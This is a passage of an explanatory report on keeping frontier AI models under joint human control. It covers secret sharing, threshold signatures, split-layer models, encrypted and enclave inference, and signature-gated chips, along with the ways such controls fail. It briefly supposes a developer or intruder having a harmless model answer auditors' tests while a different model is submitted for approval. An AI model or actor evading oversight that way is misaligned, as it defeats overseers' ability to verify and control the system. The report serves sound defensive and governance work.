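Longer lists of incidents have the same problem. Blair cites almost 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, but these range from mechanical faults to deliberate breaches of safety rules, and nobody has published a count of the occasions when all went well. The rule's most important successes may go unrecorded, since no report lists the people who decided against stealing a secret because they would have needed an accomplice.

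### Sagan's case against more safeguards

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that extra safeguards can do harm, and that more guards may make a nuclear site less secure for three reasons. Each additional guard might be a traitor. People who know that others are also checking may take less care themselves. And an organization that feels safer may take bigger risks, which cancels out the benefit.

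To illustrate the first reason, suppose that one guard in 1,000 is a traitor. A force of ten then has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. Guards do sometimes turn on the people they protect, as when two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984.

The American cases give Sagan some support. The 1977 lock let Strategic Air Command relax the requirement that both officers stay awake, which fits his third reason. Yet Blair, a critic of the Air Force, thinks the change strengthened security overall because the lock was the first technical obstacle to an unauthorized launch. The four missed checks at Minot seem to fit Sagan's second reason, although the Defense Science Board blamed shortcuts and confusion and did not say that crews were relying on one another. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board: Air Force Nuclear Management Needs Improvements* reports that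 a later review by the same board recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, which is at least consistent with the view that another check is not always worth having.

The best reply to Sagan is that extra people add less danger when none of them can act alone. An armed guard can do great harm without help, so every new guard adds to the danger, but under a two-person rule a traitor needs a partner. If any two of ten authorized people can act together, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a traitor, the chance that the group contains at least two traitors is about one in 22,000, compared with one in 1,000 for trusting a single person and one in a million for a group of just two. Sagan's warning therefore applies to enlarging the group, and much less to requiring a second person's consent. The calculation assumes that people become traitors independently, and a traitor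 who is good at recruiting colleagues would make the odds worse.

His point about carelessness is harder to answer, but the same flight to Barksdale is some evidence against it. The convoy crew there was the fifth group that should have looked inside the missiles, and it could easily have assumed that the first four had done their jobs. But the crew had no part in Minot's shortcuts, and it found the warheads by following the written procedure. By then the warheads had crossed the country and spent nine hours on an open ramp.

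## Splitting a cryptographic key among several holders

An administrator can often bypass a company's approval rule, because the rule exists only in software that the administrator runs. But nobody can read an encrypted file without its key, not even the owner of the computer that stores it, so people who divide the key among themselves share control of the file.

Simply cutting a key into pieces creates two problems. Somebody with half the digits has far fewer left to guess, and if one holder loses a piece, the file it encrypts can't be recovered. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, solved both problems with fairly simple algebra.

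### Sharing the number 7 among three people

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The person who sets up the scheme, known as the dealer, picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

At x = 0 the line has the value 7, which is the secret. The dealer gives each holder the value at a different point. The values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, and their remainders after division by 11 are the three shares: 10, 2 and 5.

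If the first and third holders meet, they know two points on the line, (1, 10) and (3, 5). Between these points, x rises by 2 and the value changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Going back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7.

The first holder can't work out the secret alone. She knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1, but the secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope. She therefore knows no more about the secret than someone without a share, and a faster computer wouldn't help her.

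For a threshold of k, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p).

Here s is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and p is a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders. Any k points determine the polynomial, while k − 1 points fit every possible secret equally well. A real key needs a much larger prime, but each share is still no longer than the key. Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas the polynomial method requires each to hold only one number.

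With five holders and a threshold of three, the group can lose any two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. He suggested choosing the threshold and the number of shares so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block it. He also proposed giving important people extra shares. If signing a company's cheques takes three shares, a vice-president might hold two and the president three, so the president could sign alone. The threshold counts shares, which may be held by far fewer independent people.

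### Signing without assembling the key

Basic secret sharing exposes the whole secret at two points, first to the dealer who splits it and later to whoever recombines the shares. In Shamir's cheque example, a device reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Anyone who had altered the device to keep a copy of the key could sign every later cheque alone. The executives would not know this had happened, and no later inspection could prove that there was no copy.

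A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a private key, and anyone can check it using the matching public key. In a threshold signature scheme, the holders of the key's shares compute the signature together "without combining the private/secret key in any single place" (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*).

The same small numbers show how this can work. The first and second holders could recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second: 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. In Schnorr signatures, a common family named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, the signer multiplies the key by a number that depends on the message, then adds a random number to hide the result. Suppose the message gives the number 4.

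- The first holder computes 4 × 2 × 10 = 80, which leaves 3, and adds a random 6 to get 9.
- The second holder computes 4 × (−2) = −8, which is the same as 3, and adds a random 3 to get 6.
- Together they have 9 + 6 = 15, which leaves 4.

A single signer with the whole key and the random number 9 would have computed 4 × 7 + 9 = 37, which also leaves a remainder of 4. The two holders got the same result, and their random numbers kept their shares hidden. Real schemes use numbers almost 80 digits long and need extra steps to stop a dishonest holder from exploiting what the others send.

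Distributed key generation removes the need for a dealer. Each holder chooses a line and privately tells each of the others its value at their point. Suppose the three lines are 2 + 5x, 4 + x and 1 + 8x. They add up to 7 + 14x, which modulo 11 is 7 + 3x, the same line as before. The first holder adds the values of the three lines at x = 1, which are 7, 5 and 9, and gets 21. Modulo 11 this is 10, the same share the dealer would have given her. The key is still 7, but nobody chose it or has seen it.

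*HE-OFT* (2026) applies key splitting to AI, in a method for several parties to fine-tune a model together without showing one another their data. Their key shares produce a joint public key that anyone can use to encrypt, but decryption needs a quorum. The method allows a quorum of any size from two up, but the implementation requires every party to take part, so any one of them can block decryption.

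### NIST's work on threshold schemes

NIST, the US standards institute, published its first report on threshold schemes in 2019, according to its list of publications, and is still collecting proposals. In January 2026, it invited teams to submit schemes for signing, decryption, key generation and other tasks. Each team must supply a detailed specification, open-source code and performance measurements, and prove that its threshold schemes stay secure when some participants actively cheat. Brandão and Peralta also want threshold signatures to pass the ordinary check for that type of signature, so existing verification software would not need to change.

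NIST has received 60 write-ups over three preliminary rounds. They include FROST, a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, and three threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers. By 2035, NIST plans to stop allowing its older, quantum-vulnerable signatures to be used on their own, so a scheme meant to guard AI systems for decades would probably need a quantum-resistant signature.

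The call set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for complete submissions and about 2027 as the expected date of a first NIST report. NIST has since said that it will confirm the submission deadlines only after the third round of talks, in September and October 2026. The report may recommend only further study. The mathematics of secret sharing is almost fifty years old, but there is no official standard yet for a whole threshold system.

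### From an encrypted file to a running model

Putting a model under threshold control first requires encrypting its weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format for this, designed so that an attacker who copies the entire file but lacks the keys cannot recover the weights or use the model. It assumes that the service handing out the keys is trustworthy and does not cover how to protect it, but without a threshold, whoever runs that service controls the model.

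The holders then share the key rather than the weights, because a key of only 32 bytes can encrypt a file that fills many disks. The developer has usually just trained the model, so it has already had the weights in readable form. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that many people end up with access to the weights because building a large model takes many teams. Unless the weights were encrypted throughout training, the other holders have to trust the developer's word that it deleted every readable copy.

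When someone wants to run the model, the holders receive a request, which should identify the exact file, the machine, its software and the purpose. Each holder decides whether to contribute a share.

The shares then go to the machine. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's account of its own service, describes a working version of this step. The service splits a key among a network of holders, who send their encrypted shares to a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area meant to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. They send them only after the enclave proves that it is running approved software. The enclave rebuilds the key in temporary memory, uses it, and erases it. The service protects users' requests and the model's answers, but the same steps could release a key for the model's weights.

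This design still assembles the key briefly inside the enclave. *HE-OFT* describes an operation that could limit the damage if the enclave fails. A quorum can convert a message encrypted under the joint key into one that only a chosen recipient can open, without rebuilding the joint key. Holders could give each model's file its own key, encrypt those keys under the joint key, and convert only the one they have agreed to release. A compromised machine would then expose only one model.

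Finally, the machine decrypts the weights and loads the model. The threshold then no longer protects that copy. The holders can refuse the next request, but they cannot secure the decrypted weights again by changing the key or erasing it from memory. Anyone who copies those weights off the machine can use them without the holders' consent.

The central weakness of key splitting is that it stops protecting the weights once they are decrypted, which matters most for models in constant use. A company that serves a model to the public keeps decrypted weights on many machines at once. The holders might meet once to approve the launch, and after that the weights would be only as safe as the machines. In Forethought's plan, once enough founding countries had agreed to decrypt the weights, the copy in use would depend on whoever ran the data centre, which in half the cases would be on American soil.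 Key splitting is much better suited to a model that nobody is supposed to be running, such as a backup copy or a system the holders have agreed to shelve.

### Unlocking data and authorizing an act

Using a decryption key or a signing key can require several holders, but the two kinds of key protect against different things. If the holders refuse to release a decryption key, the data stay unreadable whether or not anyone else cooperates. Refusing to sign has an effect only if some machine or person requires a signature. A company that has the readable weights and its own unrestricted computers can run an unsigned model.

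Signatures give the holders more precise control, though. Whoever receives a decryption key can use the decrypted file however they want, whereas a signature can authorize one act, on one machine, until a certain date. A signature also leaves a record of what the holders agreed to. Splitting a decryption key makes sense for stored weights. For a training run, a model update or a new system prompt, the holders would usually want a threshold signature, along with machines that are built not to proceed without it.

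Companies already sign models, normally with a single key. NVIDIA describes a system that lists every file in a model with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list. The computer that loads the model can then check that the files are the ones the publisher signed. In an Internet-Draft, which is not an adopted standard, Sharif proposes similar signed fingerprints of a model's weights and of all the documents in its training data. The draft uses ECDSA signatures, and several of the teams that answered NIST's call are working on threshold versions of ECDSA. In principle, a group of holders could replace the single signer without changing the software that checks the signatures.

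### Ronin and Bybit

Cryptocurrency companies have for years used schemes with several signers to protect large sums. In two of the largest cryptocurrency thefts, such schemes failed even though nobody broke the cryptography.

Ronin is a network that serves the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, moving money out of it required signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind the network, ran four, and a separate organization, Axie DAO, ran another. In November 2021, Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with a surge in traffic. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody withdrew the permission, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). Anyone who took over Sky Mavis's systems could therefore produce all five signatures.

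On 23 March 2022 attackers did so and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI put the loss at $620 million and attributed the theft to Lazarus Group and APT38, hackers linked to North Korea. Sky Mavis noticed the theft only six days later, after a user could not withdraw money. Ronin's *Back to Building* admits that the company had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals.

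Ronin formally required five validators to consent, but in practice one company's consent was enough. Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight and promised to add many more validators. A threshold of eight would have helped, because the attackers would have needed three more signatures from outside the company. Adding validators would have helped little if Sky Mavis had run them too.

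On 21 February 2025, signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Bybit required at least three signers. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that attackers had changed what the signers saw, and that the transaction they approved led to the loss of more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives the loss as about $1.5 billion and blames North Korea.

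The security firm Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems and traced the attack to the supplier of the wallet software that the signers used, DL News reported. Each signer also approved the transaction without checking its full details on the separate hardware device that held the signing keys, according to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Requiring more signers would not have helped if they had all trusted the same display.

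Two thefts provide little evidence of how often threshold schemes fail, because schemes that work don't make the news. But the thefts are useful evidence about capable attackers. American investigators blamed both on hackers working for a state, the kind of opponent that RAND's highest security levels are meant to stop. Model weights also resemble cryptocurrency in that victims are unlikely to get them back once they are stolen.

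### What signers would need to see

Bybit's signers needed a way to see the transaction without relying on the wallet software. This is fairly simple for a payment, since a small separate screen can show the amount and the destination, but it is much harder for a training run.

A key holder asked to approve a training run would want to know which code, data and starting weights it uses, how much computation it needs and where it will take place. The request might reduce this information to a few fingerprints. Each holder should obtain the files directly and compute the fingerprints on its own equipment, preferably with software from a different supplier than the other holders use. Otherwise, one compromised program could show every holder the same false summary. A holder that has already examined a set of training documents could use a signed fingerprint, like the one Sharif proposes, to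 confirm that nobody had swapped or added any.

Matching fingerprints show that the data are the same but don't show whether they are safe. No holder could read all the text that goes into a frontier model, so holders would have to search the data automatically and read samples. Even after a perfect inspection, nobody would know exactly how the model will behave until it exists. It would therefore make sense to require a second approval after training, before anyone may deploy the model.

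Updates to an existing model raise a similar problem. Holders can read every change to a system prompt, so they could reasonably sign its full text. If they compared two versions of the weights, they would see billions of slightly different numbers and learn almost nothing about what the model now does. They would have to test the new version and then sign the fingerprint of the file they tested.

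They would also need to know that the model answering their test questions was that file. A developer, or an intruder in its systems, could have a harmless version answer the questions and submit another for signature. *EigenAI* relies on deterministic inference, in which the same model and input always give identical output, so a second machine can repeat a computation and compare the results. A holder could use this method to rerun a sample of the test questions on the file it was about to sign and check that the answers matched.

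To do that, though, the holder would need the decrypted weights on a machine it trusted. If every holder insisted on its own machine, each machine would have a readable copy that could be stolen. They could agree to inspect and share a single test machine instead, but an attacker who took it over could deceive all of them at once, as happened at Bybit.

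## Running a model that no single party holds whole

A threshold on a decryption key protects a model only until a machine decrypts the weights. For every later use to require the key holders' consent too, the model would have to run without any of them ever having all of it in readable form. There are four main ways to attempt this.

| Method | Who holds what | What the parties exchange | What a dishonest party could learn | Cost |
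|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the layers | Each party holds some layers, in readable form | Intermediate results | Its own layers, and perhaps enough to retrain the rest | Little extra computation |
| Secure multiparty computation | Each party holds a random-looking share of every weight | Messages throughout the computation | Only sizes, unless enough parties pool their shares | Heavy communication |
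| Homomorphic encryption | One party holds encrypted weights, and the others share the key | Encrypted inputs and outputs | Nothing, unless enough keyholders help | Thousands of times slower |
| Secure enclave | One machine holds the weights, readable only inside it | Attestations, approvals and encrypted files | Nothing while the hardware holds, everything if it breaks | A few per cent on one chip |

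Consent would have to be mostly automatic, because a language model runs once for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and nobody could approve each run by hand. Each party would leave a server running and switch it off to withdraw consent.

### Alice holds one layer and Bob holds the rest

Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, asked whether several parties could train and use a model so that each had to consent to every pass through it. The team, from DeepMind, thought the cryptographic methods too slow for large neural networks and proposed dividing the layers instead. A network processes its input in layers, each of which works on the numbers that the previous one produced. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds all the others. Each training step goes like this:

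1. Alice runs an input through her layer.
2. She sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the output with the correct answer, and works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error.
4. He sends Alice the part of this calculation that concerns her activations, called gradients.
5. Alice uses the gradients to adjust her own weights.

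To use the finished model, Alice runs her layer and Bob runs his. If either stops, there is no answer.

The computation is the same as if one party ran the whole model, so the main drawback is the delay from the connection. Suppose Alice and Bob are 9,000 kilometres apart. A signal in optical fibre takes about 45 milliseconds each way, and every new token has to go back to Alice before the model can start on the next. This limits a single conversation to about 11 tokens per second, though they could serve many conversations at once.

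Alice sees the user's question, and Bob sees the answer. A party holding only the middle layers would see neither. It could stop the model but would find it hard to tell what the model was being used for.

### What a missing layer is worth

Alice may not need Bob's consent if she can replace his layers. She could put random weights in their place and retrain the model, starting from the weights she has. Martic and colleagues call this model completion. They assume a strong attacker who has all the training data and every weight except the missing ones.

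Their measure of hardness compares the cost of this retraining with the original cost:

hardness(α) = the lowest value, over all available retraining methods, of E[retraining steps to reach level α ÷ original steps to reach level α].

E is the expected value, and α is the share of the original progress the attacker wants to recover, so α = 1 means full performance. If the original training took 100,000 steps to reach its best result, and the fastest method gets there in 40,000 steps with a layer missing, the hardness is 0.4. Hardness is always between 0 and 1, because the attacker can at worst start from scratch. For partial recovery, hardness compares the attacker's time with the time the original training took to get that far, which is usually much shorter than the whole run.

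Martic and colleagues trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on ImageNet photographs. They also used three reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow played Atari games, and IMPALA worked on 3D mazes and puzzles in DeepMind Lab. They wiped one layer or block of each trained model at a time and then retrained it. The two main methods were to retrain the whole model or only the wiped part. The table gives the range across the wiped parts, using the median run and the faster of these two methods.

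| Model | Cost of full recovery | Cost of 80% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow, with the trained agent's experience | 39–52% | 26–35% |
| Rainbow, without it | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| IMPALA | 39–51% | 33–55% (for 90% recovery) |

Full recovery therefore took about 40% of the original training in many cases, and an attacker satisfied with a slightly worse image classifier could get one with much less training. The agents were generally harder to recover because an agent with a wiped layer plays badly and no longer produces examples of good play to relearn from. Rainbow keeps a store of past games, and recovery took much less training when the attacker had the trained agent's store. Saved transcripts of a language model's answers might help an attacker in a similar way.

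The training needed to replace a missing layer depended surprisingly little on how many weights it had. A3C's first layer has 8,192 weights, under 1% of the total, but replacing it took 66% of the original training. Replacing another layer, which has 93% of the weights, took only 33%. A party's share of the weights is therefore a poor guide to its power over the model. Martic and colleagues expected that giving each party a slice of every layer would be much less secure than giving it whole layers, because networks can learn to work with some of their units missing.

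Even the 40% is an upper bound, since a better retraining method could only lower it, and there is reason to suspect it is too high. Every AlexNet layer had a hardness of exactly 0.5 for 90% recovery. Training schedules usually cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, at planned points, and performance tends to jump after each cut. The first cut came after 60,000 batches of images in the original training and 30,000 in the retraining, also a ratio of exactly 0.5. The hardness figure probably reflects the schedule more than the missing layer, and the nearly identical figures for full recovery may have the same cause. An attacker who cut the learning rate sooner might have finished sooner.

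The models were also tiny by present standards. AlexNet had about 26 million weights and A3C about 1.3 million. Of the two image classifiers, ResNet50 was easier to complete partially, and like modern language models, it has connections that let information skip layers. Martic and colleagues did not test an attacker who had recorded the activations passed between the parties, which would show how the missing layers respond to many inputs.

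### Split models over the internet

Nobody appears to have repeated the missing-layer experiment on a large language model. The closest recent work comes from Pluralis, a company that wants strangers to train models together over the internet and share the income. This requires that no participant can take a complete copy of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) considers a participant who leaves and rejoins under new names until they have collected every part.

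Their defence is to keep changing the parts so that parts from different times don't work together. Suppose one party's part multiplies a number by 3 and the next party's part multiplies the result by 4, for a total of 12. The first party changes its 3 to 15 and the second changes its 4 to 0.8. The product is still 12, but the old 3 and the new 0.8 give 2.4. In a real model, the parties do this with large random matrices, which they then delete.

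On a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights, changing the parts every 30 seconds added roughly 3% to the response time and 10% to memory use. After 10,000 changes, the model predicted text as well as before. Long and colleagues then simulated an attacker who has every layer, each from a different time. The model assembled from these layers was no better than one with random weights, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train an equally good model from scratch.

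This test differs from wiping a layer because the attacker has all the pieces, although none of them match. It also mismatched every boundary between layers, whereas a model divided between two keyholders has only one boundary, which is presumably easier to repair. The experiments simulated all the participants on a single machine.

A split model can be trained and served over real internet connections. Long and colleagues cite Node0, a public training run that Pluralis held in 2025, and Petals, an earlier system that served a 70-billion-weight model at up to 6 tokens per second.

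In their design, several participants hold copies of each part, so the model keeps running when one of them leaves and no single participant has a veto. This suits a network of volunteers, but governments that each wanted a veto would have to give up the copies, and the model would then stop whenever one of them had a power cut. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them, and that someone could use such a network to run a harmful model that the authorities can't take down.

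They consider 60% of the training cost out of reach for even a medium-sized group of attackers. That may be true of volunteers who rent out their computers, but the keyholders of a frontier model would be states or large companies. If the model had cost $1 billion to train, having to spend $400 million or $600 million would not stop a government that badly wanted it. Splitting the layers delays defection and makes it expensive, but it offers less protection than the cryptographic methods.

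### Computing on shares

Secure multiparty computation splits every weight into shares that individually reveal nothing, much like the shares of a secret key. The parties compute with the shares and never reassemble the weights.

Suppose a weight is 7 and, as in the earlier examples, we keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. Alice holds 3 and Bob holds 4, two random-looking numbers that add up to 7. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, Alice computes 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves 4, and Bob computes 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 9. Their results add up to 13, which leaves 2, the same remainder as 7 × 5 = 35.

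Multiplication is harder when both numbers are secret. If the 5 is also split, into 2 for Alice and 3 for Bob, the product is (3 + 4) × (2 + 3). This includes Alice's 3 times Bob's 3 and Bob's 4 times Alice's 2, which neither can calculate alone. They have to exchange masked messages to calculate these terms, and in a neural network they have to do so repeatedly, because each layer uses the results of the one before.

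*FuseFSS* (2026) describes a system for running language models this way on two servers, each with its own graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. Its security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages. Under that assumption, they learn only the sizes of the data they compute with. A party that breaks the protocol is a more serious threat and takes more resources to defend against. If the two parties collude, they can add their shares together to recover the weights.

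The tests used one input of 128 tokens at a time, and *FuseFSS* estimates the response time for connections with delays of 0.5 and 4 milliseconds. Keyholders on different continents would face much longer delays. If a model needed 1,000 exchanges per token (a hypothetical but not unreasonable number), a 4-millisecond delay per exchange would add 4 seconds to each token, and a 45-millisecond delay would add 45 seconds. With split layers, the same distance adds less than a tenth of a second per token.

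### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with numbers it can't read. In a simple example, a keyholder hides the number 7 by adding a secret 5, and hands over 12. The computer doubles it and returns 24. The keyholder subtracts twice the secret, 10, and gets 14, which is twice 7. Real schemes also allow the computer to multiply encrypted numbers together, which is enough to run a neural network approximately.

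For joint control, the party with the computers would hold the encrypted weights, and the others would share the key, as in *HE-OFT*. Every answer would be encrypted, so a quorum of key holders would have to help decrypt it. Unlike ordinary encryption, this would keep the key holders in control after the model starts running. But they would need proof that they were decrypting an answer, since the same key could also decrypt the weights.

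Encryption makes the model much slower to run. *Cerium* (2025) measured how long Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, takes to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt. On one NVIDIA B200, a powerful data-centre chip, it took 241 seconds with encryption and 0.02 seconds without, a slowdown of about 12,000 times. Using eight chips cut the encrypted time to 43 seconds. Part of the slowdown comes from noise that builds up in encrypted numbers as the computer works on them. The computer has to clear this noise with a slow operation called bootstrapping, which it performed 5,890 times for this one prompt.

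Speed is improving gradually. *TurboFHE* (2026), which automatically plans how to spread the work over several chips, ran *Cerium*'s version of the model up to 1.24 times faster. *Cachemir* (2026) adapts a standard shortcut, in which a model stores its work on earlier tokens instead of repeating it for each new one. Accuracy seems to be a smaller problem than speed. *MOAI* (2026) found that encryption had a negligible effect on the accuracy of the same Llama model, although the test used inputs of only eight tokens.

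These systems are mostly designed to hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built to run on a single chip. The company can read its own weights in this setting, but joint control would require encrypting them. Multiplying two encrypted numbers usually takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one, so the measured slowdowns are more likely to understate than overstate how much joint control would slow the model.

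Training is even further off. A three-month training run slowed by a factor of only 1,000 would take 250 years. For at least the next few years, homomorphic encryption might be practical for asking a fairly small model a few important questions, but for little else that keyholders would want to do.

### Trusting a chip

A secure enclave avoids nearly all of this overhead because it runs the model on readable weights, inside hardware that is meant to keep everyone out. The chip encrypts whatever it writes to memory, using a key it creates at start-up and destroys when it stops. Before outsiders send secrets to an enclave, they need to check that it is real and runs the right software. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this check works.

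During manufacture, the chipmaker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The chipmaker publishes certificates to confirm that the matching public keys are genuine. When the machine starts, it takes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, and the chip signs the full set of fingerprints. Each party sends its data only after checking that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that it is recent, and that the fingerprints match software the party has inspected. If the software is open source and always compiles to the same file, anyone can work out the correct fingerprints independently.

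The parties still have to trust the chipmaker. Trask and colleagues' condition is that the company that owns the computers and the company that made the chips must not collude against the users. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the best-known enclaves, are all American. For the American data centres in Forethought's plan, the other members would have to consider whether the US government could compel both companies to collude.

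Physical access to the machines is another risk. Researchers with such access have broken commercial enclaves, and the host of a data centre always has it. Gekker and colleagues write that enclaves "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". Even the best current set-ups rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

Speed is much less of a problem. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate of less than 5% extra computation on its H100 chip. Older designs, in which only the main processor has an enclave, are slower. *SecureInfer* (2025) kept the sensitive parts of a model in such an enclave and ran the rest on an ordinary GPU, which took about twice as long as using the GPU alone. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports no slowdown, but it was compared with a machine that already had enclave protection switched on, so this shows only that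 its own additions add no delay.

Frontier models need many chips working together, and there is little evidence that a model can be protected at that scale. Data has to travel between chips and machines, and every connection needs protection. Trask and colleagues used a single H100 and describe encrypted clusters of many machines as the next milestone. Gekker and colleagues note that current work focuses on using models, although training involves equally sensitive material.

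### A test that both sides had to approve

The experiment by Trask and colleagues is the closest thing so far to joint control of a commercial model in operation. They designed it for AI companies and outside evaluators. The company won't hand over its weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal its test questions because the company might train on them. The same approach could let keyholders test a model without each having a readable copy.

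In a double-blind evaluation, both sides send their secrets into an enclave. One side sets up and pays for the machine. Each side checks the enclave's signed fingerprints, then uploads its files and the code it wants to run. Each can hide parts of its code from the other, provided the hidden parts use only functions that are on an agreed list and cannot send data out. The enclave runs the code only after both sides have approved it, and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

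Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. The evaluators, from the research institute AVERI and the industry group MLCommons, provided questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British AI safety institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data.

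The approvals worked as intended, but the host alone can switch the enclave off at any time. A party that hosted a jointly controlled model could therefore always veto its use, whatever threshold the parties had agreed.

The trial was also less independent than the design allows. Google made the model, owned the computers, and signed and checked the attestations, and Trask and colleagues say that this requires others to trust Google more. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much work, and it knowingly accepted this limit. Google also kept its ordinary copy of the weights outside the enclave, so the evaluators shared control only over what happened inside it. Sharing control of the model itself would require every copy to be in an enclave.

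According to Trask and colleagues, the slowest part was the legal agreements and the review of each other's code, not the computing. Those delays are tolerable for an occasional test, but a company that updates its model every week would find it much harder to get several governments to review the code each time.

### A module built to hold weights

Gekker and colleagues propose replacing the general-purpose enclave with a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the computation on them inside. It would accept inputs and return outputs but have no command for reading the weights. It would also have no operating system, which would remove most of the components an attacker could exploit in today's enclaves. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its contents.

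The weights would sit in memory that can be written only once, which would prevent theft and also stop anyone from fine-tuning the model after loading it. A party could still redirect the model with new instructions unless the device also checked those. The proposed chip would only run finished models, so the parties would need some other arrangement for training.

Nobody has built a tamper-proof device that can protect a full AI processor from a state's best attackers, and Gekker and colleagues think one is probably several years away from production. Leading firms estimate that developing a strong enough casing would alone take between 18 months and four years. The tamper-proof modules that banks and governments use for cryptographic keys contain relatively simple chips. Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of losing less than 10% of the processor's normal performance.

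The module would stop its owner from reading the weights, but it would not by itself give anyone else a say in how the owner uses them. Whether others have a say depends on who controls the keys that encrypt the weights and prove the device is genuine. In today's enclaves the chipmaker controls these keys by default. Gekker and colleagues say that weight modules may need a different arrangement and that designers should settle it early. A group could share the keys under a threshold, so that no module would load the model unless enough keyholders took part, but they would have to agree on this before the chips were made.

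## Chips that need several signatures before they run

A sealed module would protect weights that already exist. To share control over training as well, designers would have to build a consent requirement into ordinary data-centre chips. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues outlined a speculative scheme in which chips would run only after every party has signed. This would create digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large training runs and the riskiest uses of finished models. The signatories could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

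Such a scheme works only if the chip's owner can't remove the lock. A much more detailed design appeared in April 2025 in three linked reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA.

### A second processor in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a design called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with its memory and a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. Data and instructions would enter and leave through the guarantee processor, which would encrypt whatever leaves the case, keep signed records of the work, and block any job that breaks its rules.

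*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests using the network card, which connects the AI chips to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia machines, so another company could in principle fit a FlexHEG version. A monitor off the main data path would disturb the machine less, but an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

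Sensors in the case would detect a break-in and erase the keys the chip uses to sign its records. The case could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses, because otherwise anyone who opened the case would have a working chip with no lock. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

A tamper-resistant case for these chips is hard to build. The newest AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each, and the case has to release that heat while keeping tools out. Repairs are also difficult. The case is safest if nobody can ever reopen it, so a large one with many chips would need spares inside.

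### One large run, from request to execution

Suppose five states hold keys, and any run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) needs signatures from three of them. A company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the run will take nearly four months.

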